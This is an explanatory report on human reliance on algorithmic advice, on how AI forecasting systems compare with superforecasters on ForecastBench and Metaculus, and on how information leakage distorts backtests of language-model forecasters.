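Newer experiments suggest that people don't dislike algorithms from the start. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore gave people identical advice, telling some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. When guessing a person's weight from a photograph, participants moved 45% of the way toward the advice if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought people had. National security professionals, however, relied less on the algorithm's advice than laypeople did, which made their forecasts less accurate. *Watch Me Improve* (Berger, Adam and colleagues, 2021) found that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisers they didn't know. A difference appeared only after they had seen the advisers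 make mistakes, which supports the 2015 result. The difference disappeared when the algorithm visibly improved.

A little control also makes people more willing to use a model. In a 2018 follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to predict students' scores on a math test. When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged or do without them, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. In a second experiment, people were almost as willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts by only two points as when they could adjust them by ten. People may not be aware of this preference. In *Trusting Forecasts*, Önkal, Gönül and De Baets (2019) asked 134 professionals in Turkey who make and use forecasts what affects their trust. The only factor they rated below the middle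 of the scale, on average, was being consulted while someone prepares the forecast.

Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, tested what happens when people can see how a model makes its forecasts. About 230 online workers, mostly with experience in management or sales, reviewed a model's two-week sales forecasts for Walmart food products. They could change the forecasts and earned a bonus for each change that improved accuracy. One group saw only the forecasts. Another also saw how the model had built each one from the general level of sales, weekly and yearly patterns, and holidays. A third group saw those parts and could also redraw them.

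| | Forecast only | Parts visible | Parts adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that users changed | 86% | 78% | 62% |
| Total size of changes (1 = the total needed for perfect forecasts) | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Final error compared with the model's | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| Spread of that error (standard deviation) | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Satisfaction score | 5.13 | 4.74 | 4.31 |

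All three groups made the forecasts worse on average, since any figure above 1 in the third row means more error than the model had alone. People who could see the parts made smaller changes, and fewer of them made the forecasts much worse. Those who could redraw the parts had the worst results, because moving one line could shift two weeks of forecasts. But the differences in average accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. People who saw only the forecasts were the most satisfied and rated their understanding of the model highest, although they had learned the least about it.

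The users in the experiment had no information about the products beyond what the model used, so most of their changes were bound to make the forecasts worse, but the bonus encouraged them to make changes anyway. Feddersen also suspects that more experienced workers chose the version without explanations because it took less time for the same pay. A sales manager who knows about next week's promotion might benefit more from seeing the parts, since she could check whether the model had already accounted for it.

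A much larger series of experiments, with 3,800 participants, found a drawback to transparency. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed people a model that estimated apartment prices in New York. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its estimates. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, but they didn't follow them more closely when they were right. When the model badly misjudged an odd apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting it. The researchers think the extra numbers distracted them from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, pointing out the unusual features helped.

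Explanations in words can also raise trust regardless of accuracy. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), people judged product reviews and answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People and AI together did better than either alone, but explanations did not increase that gain. Language models often give explanations several paragraphs long, and in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues found that people had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, even when those answers were no more accurate. These readers would have been misled even if the explanations correctly described how the model reached its answers.

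The effect on forecasts of world events may be milder. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues let 991 people consult a language model while they forecast. The researchers instructed one version to reason like a superforecaster and another to be overconfident and ignore base rates. People using either version were roughly a quarter more accurate than people using a weaker model that gave no forecasts. The superforecaster version had a clear advantage over the overconfident one only when the researchers left out one unusual question. Participants could ask the model for its reasons, but this did not reliably show them whether it was reasoning badly.

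*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone, and providing explanations made no reliable difference. A simpler adjustment to the procedure may help more. Feddersen describes an experiment in which the forecasting researcher Paul Goodwin required people to explicitly request a change to a statistical forecast, or to give a reason for it. They made fewer harmful changes but still made the useful ones.

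## How accurate are language-model forecasters?

The best evidence about language-model forecasters comes from live tests, in which forecasters predict events whose outcomes nobody knows yet. Tests on past events are quicker, but the answers can leak to the model. Since 2024, two series of live tests, the benchmark ForecastBench and a set of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, have compared language models with top human forecasters. In both, language models trailed the best humans in 2025 and had roughly caught up by the summer of 2026.

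### ForecastBench

ForecastBench has two kinds of question, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Each round has 250 of each. Software writes the dataset questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed clashes. An example is whether a company's share price will be higher in a month than today. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and often concern one-off events. Language models have an advantage on dataset questions because they are much faster than people at looking up a long series of figures and working out how often it rises. The institute therefore considers market questions, in some ways, a better test of human-like forecasting.

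The human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions in July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). Dominus, a pseudonymous forum analyst, recalculated the benchmark's scores from its public data. AI systems have answered other questions since then, so the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose the market puts the chance of a strike at 40%, a forecaster says 50%, and the strike happens. The market's squared error is 0.6², or 0.36, and the forecaster's is 0.5², or 0.25, so the adjusted score is −0.11. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.083 and the market's was 0.100, so the superforecasters' adjusted score was about −0.017.

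This method assumes that markets were as easy to beat in 2024 as they are now. Today's systems face a harder test than the superforecasters did if AI traders have made prices more accurate since then, or an easier one if the newer questions come from sites with less careful traders.

In October 2025 superforecasters were still more accurate than the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports Brier scores of 0.081 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5. In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster predicted that AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, and the median expert said 2030.

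By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tested, for each system, the hypothesis that it was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for the top system, from Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that if Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time.

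A high p-value can mean that the test was too small to detect a difference between two forecasters, so it doesn't prove that they are equal. The superforecasters had only 57 resolved market questions, while the earlier calculation required about 440 to detect a difference of 0.02 from a market. Dominus puts the 95% confidence interval for their adjusted score at −0.035 to −0.002, so their true advantage over the market could be twice as large as estimated, or almost nothing. The overall ranking also includes 521 results on dataset questions, but many of those repeat one question with different deadlines, so they are not 521 independent tests.

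The institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and that the statistical adjustment connecting them to today's questions becomes less reliable over time. It says the overlapping confidence intervals are more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than with AI beating them. It has announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would allow a comparison with current human forecasts.

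AI systems did best on dataset questions. They matched the superforecasters on these in May, and by July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard for these questions alone. Cassi's system became the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. It breaks each question into parts, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to produce a final forecast from their reasoning.

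### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that Tetlock and Mellers founded, replied within about a week with *Not So Fast*. Tetlock also co-wrote the paper that introduced ForecastBench. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it could lose a lot of business if an AI can produce equally good ones for a few dollars. *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared constantly improving machines with a "frozen" snapshot of humans from two years earlier. The institute had already listed much the same caveat.

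The company also objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas its own teams discuss questions and revise their answers. The Good Judgment Project's experiments support the point about teams. But ForecastBench uses the median of all the superforecasters' answers, which already cancels out many individual errors, so discussion would probably have improved the median less than it improved individual forecasts in the project. The lack of updating seems less unfair, because the AI systems also give only one forecast on each market question.

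Good Judgment's third complaint is about the choice of questions. The institute's examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment points out that sports and climate databases can settle both, and calls them "dataset questions in market clothing." Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations for which there is little data. A port strike falls in between, since past strikes provide a base rate but the current dispute may be unusual. Good Judgment says that language models haven't equaled its superforecasters in its client work, but it gives no scores and admits that the sample is small.

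In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one of the superforecasters who took part in the February survey raises another concern: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance." The same problem arises when 500 unskilled vendors take one test. By August 2026, ForecastBench had more than 500 entries, many of them versions of the same systems, so luck probably contributed to the top score.

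### Copying the market price

Good Judgment also raised the possibility that AI systems score well on market questions by copying the market. The institute prepares each round ten days before forecasts are due, and it includes the market price at that time in each market question it gives to entrants. Because market prices are fairly accurate, a program can get a good score by repeating the price as its own forecast.

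ForecastBench publishes its results on an index where perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% every time scores 50. The table shows results on market questions in August 2026.

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who copies the price exactly | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

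The test models, which have no access to current news, had almost no useful information until they were given the price. They then adjusted it and scored almost three points lower than if they had simply repeated it.

(These index values are only comparable on the same date. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts were two years old, because the institute's formula includes the average difficulty of all the market questions, and that had risen.)

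Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, and 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests. Without the correction, two did: Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017). Luck alone would produce about two such results, since about 90 entries were close enough to the market to appear better by chance, and an entry with no real advantage has a 2.5% chance of doing so.

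Dominus considers it fair to judge the superforecasters and Cassi's system without the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start, but less so for Cassi's system. The institute singled it out for its high score, which must have come from mostly the same questions, so the test can't rule out that the system scored well by luck.

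The figure of 442 may also make the entries look slightly worse than they are. Dominus describes them as losing to the price they were shown, but the benchmark scores them against the price ten days later, when forecasts were due. By then traders had seen more news, and the market's Brier score had improved from 0.084 to 0.077. An entry that copied the older price could therefore count as significantly worse than the market. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 (75%) did no better than they would have by copying the older price.

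Many entries give forecasts very close to market prices. An earlier post by the institute reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it had seen, which means its forecasts rarely differed from the price by much. One anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market on 67% of questions. This doesn't prove copying, because half of the market questions have a price below 5% or above 95%, where any sensible forecaster will be close to the market.

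The superforecasters also saw the prices. One explained a forecast by writing, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." So an information advantage does not explain how the AI systems caught up. Dominus does not dispute the institute's finding of parity. Unless it was very lucky, Cassi's system can't just have been copying the price, because its adjusted score was −0.022 and copying even the latest price would give zero.

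But the prices make it easier to match the superforecasters. If two forecasters start from the same good estimate and adjust it a little, their scores will be similar even if one has much better judgment. The superforecasters were only 0.017 better than the latest price. A rival could match them with a small improvement on that price, and a difference that small is hard to measure on 57 questions.

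The result is also of limited use to the shipping manager because it depends on market prices. If no market covers her port, a system's skill at adjusting prices won't help her. ForecastBench compared its own simple models with and without prices, but there is no such comparison for the leading systems, which can search the news and may do much better than 51.5 without a price. If a market does cover her port, she can read the price for free, so a system is worth paying for only if it improves on that price.

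### The Financial Times test

In July 2026 the Financial Times compared an AI system's forecasts of the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions with those of a market and superforecasters. The comparison was a backtest on decisions since November 2024, with controls meant to keep later information from the model. Good Judgment, which had a stake in the result, says the AI and the market tied.

The AI's explanations suggest that it followed the market. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tool that calculates the chance of a rate change from futures prices. The newspaper concluded that the system lacked the judgment to see where the market was wrong. The explanations may not describe how the model really reached its numbers, but following the market would produce about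 the same score as the market's.

Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the Federal Reserve's rate decisions. In September 2025 they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at one point below 90%. The cut happened, but this adds very little evidence that the superforecasters are more accurate. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% lowers the squared error by 0.0064 if the cut happens and raises it by about 0.15 if it doesn't, so a forecaster who does this has to be right 24 times to make up for being wrong once. The Federal Reserve normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the whole test covered only about 14 decisions, and market prices usually show the likely result a week ahead.

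The company also describes the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023, when traders suddenly decided that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates. The superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI that relies on market trackers would repeat an overreaction like this, because its forecasts follow the market. This is probably true of a system that relies on them completely, but it doesn't apply to all language models, since a developer can hide market prices from a model or tell it to forecast before looking them up.

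### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

The Metaculus tournaments avoid several of these problems, because bots and humans answer the same questions in the same week. Metaculus chooses its professional forecasters, called Pros, for their accuracy on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the early 2026 contest had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15. Ten Pros answered a set of 99 of these questions that Metaculus had picked mostly at random.

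The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so this contest includes some of the teamwork that Good Judgment found missing from ForecastBench. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots don't include a market price, although a bot may find one when it searches the web.

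Metaculus then combined the forecasts of the ten Pros, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten best bots. It chose those bots by their scores on the questions the Pros had not answered, so it did not test the bots on the same results it had used to select them.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

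If the Pros gave 60% to an event that happened and the bots gave 50%, the bots' score is 100 × ln(0.5/0.6), or about −18. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of this table converts each season's average score into the probability the bots would have given to an actual outcome if the Pros had given it 60%.

| Season | Bots' average score | 95% confidence interval | Bots' forecast if the Pros said 60% |
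|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 54% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 55% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 50% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 59% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 60% |

The last result comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. The confidence interval in the last row is derived from that p-value. Chance could also easily explain the change from spring to summer, but probably not the improvement since mid-2025, because the interval for that season doesn't overlap with either of the 2026 intervals.

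In its July reply, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that the Pros led the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was accurate for the four contests up to mid-2025. But Metaculus did not publish its spring analysis, Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, until September 2, and the summer results followed in December. Metaculus offers its Pros' services to clients, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the bots' success.

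Only the best bots tied with the Pros. When Wilson combined the forecasts of all 274 bots that took part in the summer, the score was −12.08, about as bad as the best bots' score in 2024. At that score, if the Pros gave 60% to what happened, the combined bots would have given it about 53%. Adding weak forecasters to an average can make it worse, and in the spring, results began to decline once a team had more than about ten bots. A buyer who picks a bot without checking its record therefore shouldn't expect it to match the Pros.

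Individual Pros were also still ahead of individual bots. In the spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In the summer, Pros took six of the top ten places, including the top four. Metaculus warns that luck affects individual rankings more than team comparisons, because there are more chances for someone to rank too high or too low by accident.

The rankings are even less useful for choosing among the best bots. In the spring, the top ten bots' average scores ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 on a scale that compares each bot with the others. A typical confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide, which is wider than that range. Cassi, the developer of the top system on ForecastBench, had the sixth-ranked bot. Seven of the top ten makers were hobbyists, including two of the top three, so a large company's backing is not much evidence that a product is accurate.

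These results also don't apply directly to someone who types a question into a chatbot. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, which use a news search and a prompt of about 30 lines and average five answers from the same model. The best of these, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th of 173. Simple bots had often finished in the top ten in earlier seasons, but by 2026 the better bots had more elaborate software. In eight comparisons between two versions of the same model, the version given more time to reason always won, though all eight used the same questions. In November 2026, Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, and expected them to match top humans by the end of the year (Alexander 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*).

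### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is Metaculus's most popular contest for humans. Bots may enter but can't win prizes, according to Metaculus (2026). In summer 2025 an AI from the British company Mantic came eighth, which NDTV presented as a victory over humans in *AI Beats Humans In Predicting Future At International Competition* (2025). In spring 2026 humans took the first two places and Preseen's AI came third.

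Bots did better in the next Cup. On August 20, 2026, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of a human with 621, and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, *Tetlock Among the Machines*, 2026). AI systems took the top two places when the contest ended in September. No AI had won the Cup before, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

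First place in one Cup is still weak evidence about any particular system. Each season has only about fifty questions, according to Astral Codex Ten, and Aldous's simulations showed that the winner can be far down the true ranking when hundreds of people compete. The bots' results as a group are more informative because several different systems did well at once, though they may have shared some lucky guesses. De Neufville compares the recent tournaments to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems are as good as human forecasters.

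A year earlier he had written that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but he now thinks they nearly can. He works with Preseen, so he has an interest in saying so, but his examples help explain the improvement. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic in documents from Ethiopia's election board. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters to track the Pope's travels. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He used to think that forecasting depended more on judgment that is hard to put into numbers. Now he suspects that people often use such judgment because a full analysis would take them too long.

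The systems still make basic mistakes. De Neufville reports that they can't read some web pages that people can, and that they sometimes misapply the rules of probability or are overconfident in their reasoning. An unreadable page could matter a great deal to the shipping manager if it is the port authority's daily bulletin.

### What parity means in each contest

On ForecastBench, parity means that the best systems beat recent market prices by about as much as 39 superforecasters beat the prices of July 2024, and that the two groups did about equally well on questions about published data. Market questions and data questions each count for half the score, so a system can offset weaker judgment about one-off events with better statistical forecasts. The manager would need to see the market score separately, and even then she would learn only how well a system forecasts when it already has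 a market price.

On Metaculus, parity means that the combined forecast of ten selected bots gave about the same probability to what happened as the combined forecast of ten Pros. The summer result doesn't rule out a real difference in either direction. If the Pros gave 60% to the actual outcome, the confidence interval means the bots could have given it anywhere from 56% to 64%. This contest is the closest to the manager's problem, since it uses new questions that resolve within months and doesn't give the bots a market price. To match what was tested, though, she would have to combine several systems with good records instead of buying one.

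Parity in the Cup means only that bots and humans now compete for the top places. Entrants choose to take part, and some of the humans already use AI for research, so the human results partly reflect the AI's work. None of the three contests mainly tests the kind of question she may ask next, such as how much a strike would delay her cargo if she didn't reroute it.

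## Can tests on past events be trusted?

A developer who changes a forecasting system's instructions wants to know quickly whether the change helped. A live test takes months, because the questions have to resolve first, and by then the developer may have switched to a newer model. Developers therefore often use a backtest, in which the system forecasts past events as if they had not happened yet. They can score thousands of forecasts in an afternoon and repeat the test after every change.

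A backtest is only fair if the system uses no information from after the supposed forecast date. The simplest precaution is to choose questions that resolved after the model's training data ended. But Paleka and colleagues point out that this leaves fewer and fewer questions to test on, because developers now release models sooner after the training data ends and replace them faster. Using only these questions also limits the test to short-range forecasts. If the training data ended four months ago, nobody can yet score the model's year-ahead forecasts.

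### How later information gets in

Sometimes the fact that a question has resolved gives away the answer. In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher in 2025 might include the question in a backtest. Nobody could have confirmed a yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is no.

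In the same way, the fact that a question has already resolved can reveal that the answer is yes. Danny Halawi and colleagues built a dataset from questions that had resolved by January 2024, and one of them asked whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Only a yes could have settled that question so early. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset and at least 10% of those in another had this problem. They recommend using only questions that would have been settled by the time of the test whatever the answer.

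Web searches are a larger source of leaks. Developers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to pages from before 2020, the top results included an article about how the Electoral College works. Few people connected that date with American politics until rioters attacked the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The article may have been published before 2020, but today's search engine ranks old pages partly by what people have cared about since.

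In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often date limits fail. For each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions, they set the limit to the day the question opened and collected about 100 pages from Google. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the answer. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence from after the limit, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright.

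Many of these pages had changed since their publication. One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2017 database updated with launches through 2023, and a 2016 article shown beside a link to news of a launch in December 2023. Other pages had false dates, such as one supposedly last updated in 2020 that mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A page can also reveal an outcome by not mentioning an event. CNN's timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which answered a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

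To measure how leaks affected accuracy, the researchers gave a language model 93 questions from 2025 for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer. The model's Brier score was 0.24 both without any pages and with only clean pages, but 0.11 with the pages that leaked strong evidence. The effect on a whole backtest would be smaller, because these questions had the worst leaks. Backtests on older events are more exposed to leaks, since website owners have had longer to update their pages. About 46% of the pages for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for 2025.

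A developer can search saved copies of web pages so that the pages don't change. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays old Polymarket questions and lets the model read only Reddit posts written before the forecast date, from a fixed collection. This is much safer than a date limit on live web search, but the system has far fewer sources than it would normally use. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) keeps the open web as a source and filters search results before the model sees them. This preserves more sources, but the filter has to catch every leak.

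Training data can also contain events from after its official end date. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model normally responded that it had no information about later events. But when Paleka and colleagues gave its cutoff as November in the prompt, it correctly gave November 15 as the date of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. The two governments did not announce the date until November 8. The answer may have been a guess, because in October newspapers were already discussing a November meeting. A model's training data can't include events after its release, so the release date is a safer limit than the stated cutoff.

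The last leak comes from the questions themselves. To get enough of them, some researchers have language models write questions from news articles published after the supposed forecast date. News mostly reports things that happened, so the answer to these questions tends to be yes. One example is whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Nobody would have asked this in advance, and a forecaster who suspects where the question came from can safely answer yes. Paleka and colleagues trained a small 2021 language model on such a dataset without giving it any news. It answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

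| Problem | Questions tested | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Early resolution reveals the answer | Halawi and colleagues' dataset | at least 3.8% |
| Resolution date makes the answer trivial | A second dataset | at least 10% |
| Search returns strong later evidence | Metaculus questions | 71% (Google), 81% (DuckDuckGo) |
| Search returns the answer itself | Metaculus questions | 41% (Google), 55% (DuckDuckGo) |
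| Nobody would have asked the question beforehand | A dataset written from news | over 90% |

The last figure is Paleka and colleagues' own subjective estimate.

### Telling a model to forget

Developers could use many more old questions if they could tell a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions that had resolved before their training data ended than on later ones. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed 48% of this difference. It removed 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics, perhaps because the training data contains so much about elections and wars. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so reading it would not have exposed the problem.

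These percentages are right only if the remaining difference comes from leakage, but the later questions may have been harder. To check, Li and colleagues compared two models on the same questions from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered most or all of that period, did better, scoring 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. The difficulty of the questions can't explain this reversal. DeepSeek-V3.2 may have memorized the outcomes, or its training data may have included other news from those months that made them easier to guess.

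### Why scores alone cannot reveal leakage

A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, the tester suspects that it memorized the answers. Zhang and Stadie (*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, 2026) show that this check can flag models that have memorized none of the answers. For each of five leading models, they took only ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after the model's cutoff and split them into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score relative to human forecasts.

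The likely reason is that a model's knowledge goes out of date. Someone who stops reading the news in January will forecast February better than June, without cheating. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five models on the same short period, from March to July 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

They also prove that no analysis of the forecasts, outcomes and dates alone can measure leakage, however many questions the test includes. A model's measured error equals its error without leakage minus the amount by which leakage reduced it, and the backtest shows only the result of this subtraction. If the measured Brier score is 0.10, the score without leakage could in principle be anything from 0.10 (no leakage) to 1 (the worst possible score). More questions would make the 0.10 more precise but would not narrow this range.

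Without leakage, the model's score may be no better than the 0.25 anyone gets by always answering 50%. Bridgewater's system scored 0.36 on live questions without search, and lower is better. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't rule out leakage, because if the earlier questions were harder, leakage could have improved the model's scores on them to match the later ones.

### How much a partial leak is worth

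A model doesn't have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie treat a leaky forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast *h* and the outcome *o* (1 or 0). The weight on the outcome is *w*, which runs from 0 for no leakage to 1 for perfect memory:

Leaky forecast = (1 − *w*) × *h* + *w* × *o*

The distance between this forecast and the outcome is (1 − *w*) times the honest distance. Squaring it gives a Brier score of (1 − *w*)² × *b*, where *b* is the honest Brier score. The saving from leakage is therefore

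*b* − (1 − *w*)² × *b* = *b*(2*w* − *w*²)

Suppose a model with no knowledge of the outcome would have given a port strike a 40% chance, and the strike happened. Its Brier score would be 0.6², or 0.36. If the leaked outcome gets a weight of 0.5 in the forecast, the forecast rises to 70% and the score improves to 0.3², or 0.09. That is three-quarters of the improvement that perfect recall of the outcome would give. Even a weight of 0.3 gives about half of it.

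The formula also implies that leakage improves scores most on surprising events. If the model would have given the strike a 90% chance without leakage, its score would already be 0.01, and remembering the outcome could lower it by only that much. So a leaky backtest is most misleading about events the model would otherwise have thought unlikely, and predicting those may be why someone wants a forecasting system.

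Zhang and Stadie tested the formula by creating leaks on purpose. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, including invented news articles about 988 forecasting questions, except that only one copy's articles stated the outcomes. A single article with the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. With 64 articles, the gain was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of the questions but only 0.010 on the easiest fifth. The formula predicted most of the results well but overestimated the gain on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of what it had read.

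### Two ways to measure leakage

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest. One possible method is to check whether forecast error jumps at the model's training cutoff. A model's background knowledge should fade gradually as events get further from its training data, while memorized outcomes should stop at the cutoff. If so, a jump in error there measures the leakage just before it. The method needs an accurate cutoff date and many questions about events on both sides of it, and it doesn't measure leakage about events long before the cutoff.

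A jump in error at the cutoff can reveal a leak without accurately measuring its effect. In the experiment with planted leaks, the leaky copy's error jumped by 0.052 and the clean copy's by 0.012, so the method found the leak. But the leak had reduced error by only 0.024 on average. The jump was too large because the planted articles had also taught the leaky copy that most events don't happen, which made its forecasts worse after the cutoff. In ordinary training, the jump may instead be too small, because little text about the last few weeks' events exists by the cutoff.

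Zhang and Stadie found that GPT-5.5's error on forecasting questions rose by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, compared with live forecasts by earlier OpenAI models. That estimate rests on only 60 questions from before the cutoff. Compared with models from other companies, the rise was 0.034 and could have been due to chance, although those models may have memorized some of the same outcomes. Three other leading models showed no significant rise.

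The other remedy is to compare the model with a clean one, whose training data ended before any of the questions resolved. The clean model's scores show how much performance changes over time without leakage. Suppose a vendor's model and a clean model get these Brier scores:

| | Before the vendor's cutoff | After the cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's model | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Clean model | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.03 |

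The clean model's error rose by 0.03 without any leakage, so the remaining 0.05 of the vendor's change is the estimated leakage. Adding this to the vendor's error of 0.10 gives 0.15. The clean model can be less accurate overall, but without leakage the two models' errors would have to change by the same amount. If the clean model is too weak to benefit much from fresh knowledge, the method will count the vendor's benefit from fresher knowledge as leakage.

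Zhang and Stadie applied this method to five models that had done better on earlier questions. None showed significant leakage with GPT-5 as the clean model. When they used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the leakage estimate for their main model rose to 0.055, as they had expected from a poor match.

But these tests could not reliably detect leakage smaller than 0.046 to 0.098, depending on the model. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best language model on ForecastBench by 0.020. Leakage too small for the tests to detect could therefore make a model look better than superforecasters when it is worse.

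### Checking the reasons claim by claim

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) describes a system that tries to remove leaks instead of measuring them, by checking each reason a model gives for its forecast. The model first searches with a date limit and writes a draft forecast with its evidence. A second model checks when each claim in the draft first became public, searching further if the date is doubtful. The system discards claims from after the forecast date, looks for replacements and checks those too. It then makes a new forecast from the remaining claims. Stadie is also affiliated with Bridgewater's AI lab, so he has an interest in the subject.

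The researchers had the model repeat its forecast with different subsets of the claims, then estimated each claim's influence and the share of the total influence that came from leaked claims. The table shows results for 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs.

| Model | Leaked share, search only | Leaked share, with checking | Brier score, search only | Brier score, with checking |
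|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 1.8% | 0.146 | 0.161 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 8.9% | 1.0% | 0.122 | 0.126 |
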